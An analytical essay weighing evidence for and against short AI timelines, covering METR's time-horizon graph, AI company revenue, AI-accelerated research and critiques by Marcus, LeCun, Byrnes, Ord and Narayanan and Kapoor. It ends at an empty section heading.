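METR's graph has become very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the *AI 2027* team called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The graph has also drawn severe criticism, which Yarrow Bouchard summarised in a comment on Schubert's essay. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis concluded that using the graph to predict future AI abilities is misguided. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, thought it contained too many compounding errors to support any meaningful conclusion, and told a reader who asked that it should not change anyone's mind at all.

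METR's own staff have documented many weaknesses. Few of the tasks are long. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR originally had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress took place. Their topics were public, so a company could have trained its models for them, even by accident. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. None takes longer than 30 hours, so a forecast about month-long tasks is about tasks more than five times longer than any METR had tried.

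In March, METR (2026) tested how much its results depend on its analytical choices. About 80% of its estimated task lengths are probably within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, just as the highest scores in an exam probably include some luck. Correcting for this might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

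The shape of the curve can also give a better model a lower score. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve and pushes the 50% horizon up. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results to show perfect success on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A handful of tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. Without the tasks METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few machine-learning problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

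These are good reasons not to take any single horizon literally, but they cast much less doubt on the trend. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours, about 200 times as long, which is one doubling every four and a half months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time would still be just over five months. Starting from the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes would delay the one-month horizon by only two to five months. In a post about the method's limitations, one of the original researchers at METR (2026) says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he stands by the long-run slope.

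The defence is weaker for the recent acceleration. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that only the newest models succeed at long tasks, so if METR systematically misjudges how long those tasks take people, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. And doubling the time a task takes a person doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

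Some of the growth measured since 2024 must have come from crossing that easy stretch. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a one-hour horizon, was already past it in February 2025. The horizon then doubled about every three months to reach Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or every four months on the lower figure. So the easy stretch can't explain most of the past year's growth.

### What the tasks leave out

The more serious objection is that METR's tasks aren't much like most jobs. METR designs them to be self-contained, with a clear goal that a computer can check. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, knowing nothing about the project. Someone who already works on the project might need far less time. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

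Companies also train their models on automatically checked tasks, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to make the models look more capable than they are. METR's November tests offer limited evidence about other kinds of tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been wary of claims based on benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised but welcomed the change of approach.

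METR says some work isn't worth automating unless the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly if mistakes are costly and hard to spot. It can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. But the 80% horizon is still far shorter. For Mythos Preview, it is about four hours by Naam's account, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%.

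Schubert concedes that METR's results may not carry over to messier work. Although the results don't show when AI will be able to do most intellectual jobs, they show very fast improvement on a kind of work that people pay a lot for, so Witkin's zero seems too low.

### Other tasks and other measures

METR looked for the same trend outside its own tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers self-driving, using a computer through its screen, and other sets of tasks, though the data for many of them are less robust. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A robot directed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

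Other organisations, including an Australian AI safety group and FutureTech, a research group at MIT, have reported doubling times of about four months on different tasks. In the discussion under Schubert's essay, Bouchard objected that applying METR's method again doesn't answer criticism of the method. He also noted that FutureTech put all the necessary information in the prompt and gave full marks to any work that was above average. Another commenter replied that the replications do answer the charge that METR's results come from an odd choice of tasks or people, because they used different ones. The replications make it unlikely that the growth is a quirk of METR's tasks, but like METR, they mostly used clear, self-contained problems.

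The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a broader view by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but they aren't independent, because both depend on benchmarks and companies train hard for the abilities that benchmarks test.

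Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a unit of AI ability that works like a degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A benchmark score might rise steadily while usefulness jumps, or the reverse. This counts equally against claims that AI is improving "exponentially" in general and claims that it has hit a wall.

### Revenue

Schubert thinks revenue is the most direct evidence because people are spending money on AI they already use. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so overall growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total increased. A commenter on Schubert's essay calculated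 that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in one quarter, and cited a report from early May that it was approaching $45 billion a year.

Most of these figures are annualised, which means they scale recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic and OpenAI calculate theirs differently, so comparing the two companies can mislead. The $45 billion figure came from a press report, not audited accounts. Even so, an error of 20% or 30% would hardly matter next to growth of several hundred percent.

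The weaker of the skeptics' two replies is that AI is a bubble. Schubert answers that the term fits share prices and investment better than customer spending, because people who use AI every day are unlikely to be wrong about whether it helps them. This is mostly right, although some customers are probably start-ups spending investors' money, and others may be paying for a year to find out whether the tools work. That spending could shrink quickly if investors lost confidence.

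Bouchard also replies that narrow AI can make a lot of money without leading to AGI. Craig Green, another commenter, thought today's models could already drive significant economic growth even if technical problems held up AGI. Neither Schubert nor the total revenue figures can rule this out. A breakdown of revenue by occupation would be more informative. If nearly all the money came from programmers, that would suggest AI is a very good programming tool, but similar growth in law, accounting and research would be harder to explain that way.

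Schubert's own claim about revenue is more modest than a prediction of AGI. He says that on plausible extrapolations, AI would become a large share of the economy within a decade, and that very long timelines would require growth to slow dramatically. Tenfold annual growth can't last, since it would take Anthropic's revenue from $45 billion to $4.5 trillion in two years. But growth of about 72% a year would take it to $10 trillion in ten years.

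Ordinary experience with young companies gives a wide range. A projection cited in the same discussion found that fast-growing software firms' growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. If Anthropic's rate began at tenfold a year and fell by a third with each doubling, it would reach $10 trillion in about six years. If the rate fell by half each time, it would take about twenty. So revenue can support Schubert's claim without anybody assuming that current growth continues, but a fairly normal slowdown could also push the date well beyond his decade. (Whether anyone is entitled to extend such a trend without an account of its causes is a further dispute.)

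### AI that speeds up AI research

All these extrapolations assume a constant rate of growth. If AI speeds up AI research, and the resulting models speed it up again, progress will be faster than the extrapolations predict. The best-known evidence that this has begun is METR's estimate, in its November report on Anthropic, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

Part of that evidence is public. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with wide uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Three of the models behind the estimate finished training between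 July and October, and Anthropic hadn't released them. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that these models matter a great deal, because anyone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump with Mythos.

Anthropic had been more cautious in August. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in its public report but put it below a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July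 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR therefore disagreed more about how to describe the speed-up than about its size.

The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident in that conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

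The most dramatic productivity figures are the least reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered without much thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to them. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say by how much. He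 also repeated METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

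Naam uses these figures, and similar ones from Google, as his main evidence against the forecasters. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from the Epoch index and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. METR had warned that a specialist might finish its tasks up to ten times faster than its paid testers, but even a tenfold difference explains only part of the gap. Naam also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

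His case about the *level* of ability is strong, and it should make anyone hesitate to read METR's hours as hours of real work. His case about the *rate* of improvement is weaker because it depends on using an 80% success threshold. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they had completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The length of task they could finish about a third of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's long-run trend. Researchers may have learned to give the agents more suitable work, and OpenAI is evaluating its own product. But on these figures, OpenAI's agents are quickly getting better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

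## The technical case against short timelines

Gary Marcus thinks this kind of unreliability comes from the way language models work, and that more training of the same sort won't remove it. In the summer of 2025 he drafted a list of their failings, which he published in 2026 in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. The list ranges from telling the time and comparing decimals to planning, causal reasoning and working without supervision. He saw no principled solution to any of the deeper problems, and wrote that expecting companies to solve all of them in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief".

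The argument is strong largely because an AI that could do most intellectual work would need all the abilities that such work commonly requires. Companies are rapidly improving the abilities they know how to train, but they could do so for years and still lack one they don't know how to train. People with short timelines partly agree. By late 2025 Demis Hassabis was saying that AGI still needed breakthroughs in continual learning (learning that carries on after training), in models of how the world works, and in reasoning and planning. His forecast has since become shorter, so people can agree about what is missing and still disagree about how soon someone will develop it.

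Marcus reprinted his list without saying which failings the newer models still had, and some of it was out of date. For example, he had seen no evidence that models could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in "menial work", such as autocomplete for coding, but by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks. The rest of the list needs closer reading because it mixes failures that anyone can check, such as miscounting letters, with theories about why they happen.

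### Unfamiliar cases

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training examples well. Marcus argues that a network trained this way does well on cases that resemble its examples and poorly on cases that don't, a view he traces to his 1998 analysis of much simpler networks. In one of his old examples, a network learns to repeat binary numbers. If it trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, it gets odd numbers wrong because it has never had to put a 1 in the last place. A child would grasp the rule from a few examples. On this view, more data widens the range of familiar cases without teaching the model the rule, so the model will look impressive on average but fail unexpectedly on something simple.

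Marcus had been publishing examples of such failures for years. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 the start of a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, and it put the total at five. It also wrote that someone who grew up on Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. GPT-3, released that year, fixed many of these mistakes but made others. Given a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 wrote that the person then died.

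In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes trying both sets of prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022. The model got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked, and he gave it four and a half out of six on a sample from the other set. GPT-4 later got all of Marcus's prompts right, according to Platformer.

Marcus's answer, that companies train their models on his published examples, describes a real problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can fix real software faults, and reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. (The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.) But his answer explains less about his own prompts. Alexander paired each GPT-2 prompt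 with a similar question of his own to see whether OpenAI had added Marcus's answers by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. Still, Alexander's questions were of the same type as Marcus's famous ones, and a fair test needs problems that neither the company nor its model has seen.

In spring 2025, results on such tests supported the skeptics. On a set of mathematics problems too new to be in any model's training data, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and every other model scored under 5%. The models also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. In each puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People can solve these without special training. The foundation meant the test as a fairly low bar, so a high score wouldn't make a system AGI, but years of low scores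 would have suggested that progress had stalled.

The foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts the model into small games without instructions, so the model has to discover by trial what its actions do and what counts as winning. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Scores on all three tests have risen very quickly:

| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
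|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | above 90% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's memory features | none | 99.9% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got both of the September scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With a harness that let it use OpenAI's features for managing what it keeps in view as it plays, it scored 99.9%. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing companies.

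The FrontierMath scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath in June 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra later solved the only Tier 4 problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to distinguish the best models from one another.

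Models of this kind can solve puzzles whose rules they have never seen, and anyone who thought otherwise in 2025 was wrong. A company can train its models on thousands of home-made puzzles in the same format, which may explain part of the rise in scores. But a network that could handle only near-copies of its training examples would not score 62.7% on unfamiliar games, let alone 99.9%.

Marcus wrote that models "struggle" with unfamiliar circumstances, a claim no score could settle. He also told Newton in 2024 that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because companies had added something besides more data and computing power. Companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on tools that manage a model's memory, so he can fairly say he was right. But almost any improvement would count as adding something else, so his prediction could hardly have been wrong.

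Marcus's complaint about reliability is stronger, because people can measure reliability and it is still poor. He points to self-driving cars, which by 2025 had not yet driven through a Buffalo winter, though they could get around Menlo Park a decade earlier. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, summarises a simple model in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a task would take a person. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours. METR's 80% figure for Opus 4.6 was a little over one hour. Opus therefore failed short tasks more often than a constant risk would imply, which fits Marcus's complaint that these systems fail at things that look easy.

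### Models of the world

Marcus thinks many of these failures occur because language models lack a stable model of the world. A world model is an internal record of what exists and how it changes, which a system can use to predict the result of an action before taking it. A chess player, for example, has one for the board. Companies have trained language models on the rules of chess and on many games, yet Marcus wrote in 2025 that the models couldn't reliably stick to legal moves and that a $55 Atari 2600 could beat one. He takes this as a sign that they don't keep track of the pieces.

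Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn from it how that world works. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that would learn largely by observation, for example from video. It would predict what happens next in outline rather than in every detail, and it would plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he still calls language models "not a viable path".

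LeCun has also argued that errors pile up when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that n words all stay on course is (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of staying on course, and a 12,000-word answer has almost none. This argument is out of date for reasoning models, because the formula assumes that a model never notices and fixes its mistakes, and reasoning models often do. The first version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each problem in a mathematics competition, and such models generally do better on hard problems when they write more.

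ARC-AGI-3 also counts against the broader claim, because a player has to work out how a small world responds to its actions. Astra's scores suggest that a language model can build something that functions as a world model, at least for a simple game. The physical world is much harder, as METR's two-minute horizon for a robot making coffee shows. But if AGI means the ability to do most intellectual work, it may not need a good grasp of the physical world.

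In his list, Marcus doesn't specify what level of performance would convince him that a system has a stable world model, so he could attribute any success to skilful imitation. His specific claims are much easier to test. For example, anyone could have a current model play a hundred games of chess and count the illegal moves.

### Learning after training

Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability because their weights stop changing when training ends. If a user explains something on Monday, the model will have no record of it in a new conversation on Tuesday unless the system saved notes. Within a conversation, the model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at once.

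Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that present methods can't fill this gap. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, teaches it to imitate what people have written. But as a person masters a subject, her brain changes over weeks or months. A model with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its temporary calculations, and Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice.

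Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose a company removed all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The ideas in linear algebra depend on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks that allows too few steps to build the whole chain of ideas from nothing. It then has to start again on the same text for the next token, and any notes it has written only add to the text it can't understand. A student with the same textbooks would eventually succeed, because studying would change her brain.

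Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes thinks the result he expects fits what people see. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data, which suggests to him that models get most of their understanding there. Models are also more likely to fail in a company's private code if it has many interlocking quirks that nobody has described online. He also says mathematicians seem to agree that models haven't come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. That judgement was about the models of the time and needs rechecking as models get better at mathematics.

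One commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but did not accept that all future models must. The commenter argued that a model can write itself an explanation of matrices, which its early layers can then use when it works on eigenvectors, and that reinforcement learning could reward it for writing notes that suit it. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations and that the notes would be no different. The commenter also doubted that an AI would need to master a new branch of mathematics to automate AI research, since so much of that work uses ideas already in the training data. I think this is the better objection. Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, the limit might not matter for most office jobs, where people often learn a lot but seldom anything so different from what they already know.

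Researchers are also working on ways to keep changing the weights. In February 2026 the company Sakana published a method called Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network immediately turns a document into a small adjustment to the main model's weights. Byrnes thinks the idea is neat but doesn't count it as real continual learning. Frequent retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets much worse at its old ones. Nobody appears to have shown publicly how to turn a system's daily work into good training examples and train on them without damaging its existing abilities.

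Meanwhile, companies have enlarged the context window and improved the notes. Ord mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of a million tokens. Once it is full, the system has to compress earlier material and loses detail. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that better handling of context and notes can improve performance a lot without changing the weights, though a short game needs far less memory than a year in a job. The limit Byrnes describes still applies, and his prediction about linear algebra is more precise than anything on Marcus's list. Byrnes doesn't conclude from this limit that AGI is far off, because he thinks a different method could arrive quickly.

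### From checkable tasks to messy ones

A computer can check the answers to ARC puzzles, FrontierMath problems, and most of the problems companies use for reinforcement learning. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord explains why skills learned through such training might stay narrow.

In pre-training, a model gets a correction after every token. Early on, each correction carries up to about 16 bits of information, enough to pick out one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. This falls to about 3 bits once the model can predict most of what comes next. In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail grading, the model gets at most one bit from a whole attempt. Attempts ran to more than 10,000 tokens for the early reasoning models, and Ord guesses at a million or more for the longest tasks that models could manage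 in 2025. A million tokens of ordinary text could provide up to three million bits, compared with at most one bit from a million-token attempt at a task.

An attempt yields a full bit of information only when the model passes half the time, because predictable results carry less information. At a 99% success rate, the average attempt yields about 0.08 bits. Companies therefore have even less information to work with when they try to make a fairly reliable model extremely reliable.

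Reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked very well, and Ord's best guess is that it produces deep skill in a narrow area. DeepMind once hoped that a system trained on one Atari game would learn others more easily, but the training usually made them harder to learn. Its superhuman Go program couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. Pre-training improved models in thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted. Ord expects fewer of these untargeted improvements from now on, which would make a rising benchmark score weaker evidence of progress on other tasks.

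He cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less. He adds that partial marks would provide more than one bit per attempt, and that learning whether an attempt succeeded may be far more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty web comment.

The evidence since then mostly supports Ord. In 2025, the skills models learned from checkable problems carried over poorly to everyday tasks, and in November 2026 METR still found models much weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. FrontierMath fits the same pattern, because answers are easiest to check in mathematics. But companies can apply reinforcement learning to one new field after another, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into doing so. If they can find a way to grade most kinds of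 office work, weak transfer may slow them down without stopping them. Outsiders can't easily test Ord's hypothesis, because companies don't publish a list of what they have trained their models to do.

### The price of longer thinking

Ord also argues that the reasoning models' gains are expensive to use and will be hard to repeat. Reinforcement learning can help a model give better answers with the same amount of reasoning, or it can teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer.

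To separate the two effects, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumes Anthropic built it from. Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used, then read off its score at the earlier model's token count. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the total gain was 34 percentage points. At equal length the gain was only 6 points, and the other 28, or 82%, came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Length accounted for 63% of the gain on a set of PhD-level science questions and 92% on a mock mathematics competition. These figures come from one pair of models, and Ord says the more important question is what happens between one generation of reasoning models and the next.

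*How Well Does RL Scale?* uses charts from OpenAI to compare two ways of improving o1's performance. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

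Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take. Jumps of that size each took about 100 times as much pre-training, which other researchers think is worth about 1,000 times as much thinking time. Matching the gain from a given increase in thinking time takes the square of that increase in reinforcement learning, so another jump would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

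Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. Going from o1 to o3 took ten times as much reinforcement learning but may have raised the total cost of training by only about a tenth. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Elon Musk's xAI seemed to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. For xAI, a millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then using five years of the world's electricity. Ord thought in October 2025 that companies might manage one more cheap tenfold increase.

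Epoch agrees that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain but doubts that it will stay expensive. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching any level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as chips improve and companies train smaller models to imitate larger ones. For example, scoring 27% on FrontierMath took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, which cut the cost threefold even though each token was more expensive. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch admits that costs may fall more slowly in real use than on benchmarks, because the smaller models tend to be more brittle.

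It also gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read the slopes off charts that have few data points and from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on one axis. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the simpler objection that longer tasks cost more whoever does them. If an AI's bill doubles because it can now do tasks twice as long, it still costs the same share of what a human would be paid for the work, and the gain can be repeated. Hiring a person comes closer to being cheaper only if that share rises. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came without such a rise, but it illustrates this with made-up data and doesn't measure the share.

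In February, Ord expected companies to return partly to pre-training and to rely on a mixture of methods. He never predicted that progress would stop in 2026. The best score on Epoch's index has kept rising steadily, so if cheap reinforcement learning has run out, companies have so far found something else or paid more. Ord also argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that steady gains from computing power require exponentially growing inputs, which can't continue for ever. This broader point is hard to dispute and is a good reason to expect an eventual slowdown, but it doesn't show when the slowdown will come.

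### Alexander's hype cycle

After going through Marcus's prompts in 2022, Alexander described what he called the AI hype cycle. In this cycle, someone releases an AI that does amazing things. A critic, usually Marcus, shows it failing at something trivial and argues that the task requires true intelligence. Within a few months or years, a bigger model of the same kind does the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. Alexander advised anyone unimpressed by an AI to wait a year or two. A forecaster who followed that advice would have done well at predicting AI progress on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath.

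Alexander was clear that this didn't prove Marcus wrong. He gave the example of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that would answer "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation as if it had just begun. A programmer could easily fix that, then fix the next complaint, and the result would still be nothing like a human mind.

Marcus made much the same point in his replies. He granted that a correct answer to any given example had become more likely, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away, in a passage Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He also complained, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, that Alexander had portrayed him as claiming that GPT's failures "prove" purely statistical AI is a dead end.

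The record of supposed limits that AI has overcome is also a biased sample. Critics tend to publish failures that fit into a short prompt, and these are the easiest for a company to notice and fix. A limit such as the lack of continual learning takes months to test properly, so it rarely appears on lists of things AI was supposed never to do.

Still, a long run of failed objections should make people less confident in the next one. How much it should shorten their timelines depends on how many abilities are still missing. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80% chance of being solved by 2030. If they are independent, companies have only about a 33% chance of solving all five. If one advance would solve most of them, the chance is closer to 80%. Alexander's pattern supports a fairly high chance for each ability, but it can't be used to estimate how many are left.

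## The case from slow adoption and commercial hype

Even if companies overcame all those technical limits by 2030, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University would expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but only as people learned to use them and rebuilt their work around them.

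Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they don't mean AI is trivial or that its effects are predictable. They don't consider themselves skeptics, and they think their expectations for AI's effect on jobs are towards the aggressive end of what economists expect. They also don't predict that AI will stop improving. They found it strange that interest in their paper surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. In their view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their forecast.

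The forecast is about what people do with AI, so benchmarks and time horizons can't do much to test it. It is fairly specific about the near term. When the *AI 2027* team asks the forecast's proponents what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They offer the forecast as the median outcome but haven't put probabilities on it.

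### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan, in a World Bank talk with the same title as the paper, divides the process into four steps and gives each its own speed limits:

| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Turning an able model into a reliable tool |
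| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, uses law to illustrate the scheme. A new language model is an invention. It may pass the bar exam, but practicing law involves different work, so a company has to build the model into a research tool that doesn't make up cases. The company must then persuade law firms to use the tool. A firm that bills by the hour may also have to change how it charges, since its lawyers will finish sooner.

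Factories were slow to reorganize around electricity. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. The large gains came decades later, once they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they needed experience on real roads to improve, but companies couldn't let them drive there much while they still drove badly.

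A household in the 1990s had to buy a computer before it could use the internet, while a new AI ability can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why AI's spread feels so fast, but they distinguish having access to a tool from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The use of reasoning models then rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so in this case a single product update was enough to overcome slow adoption.

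### Safety and the sepsis tool

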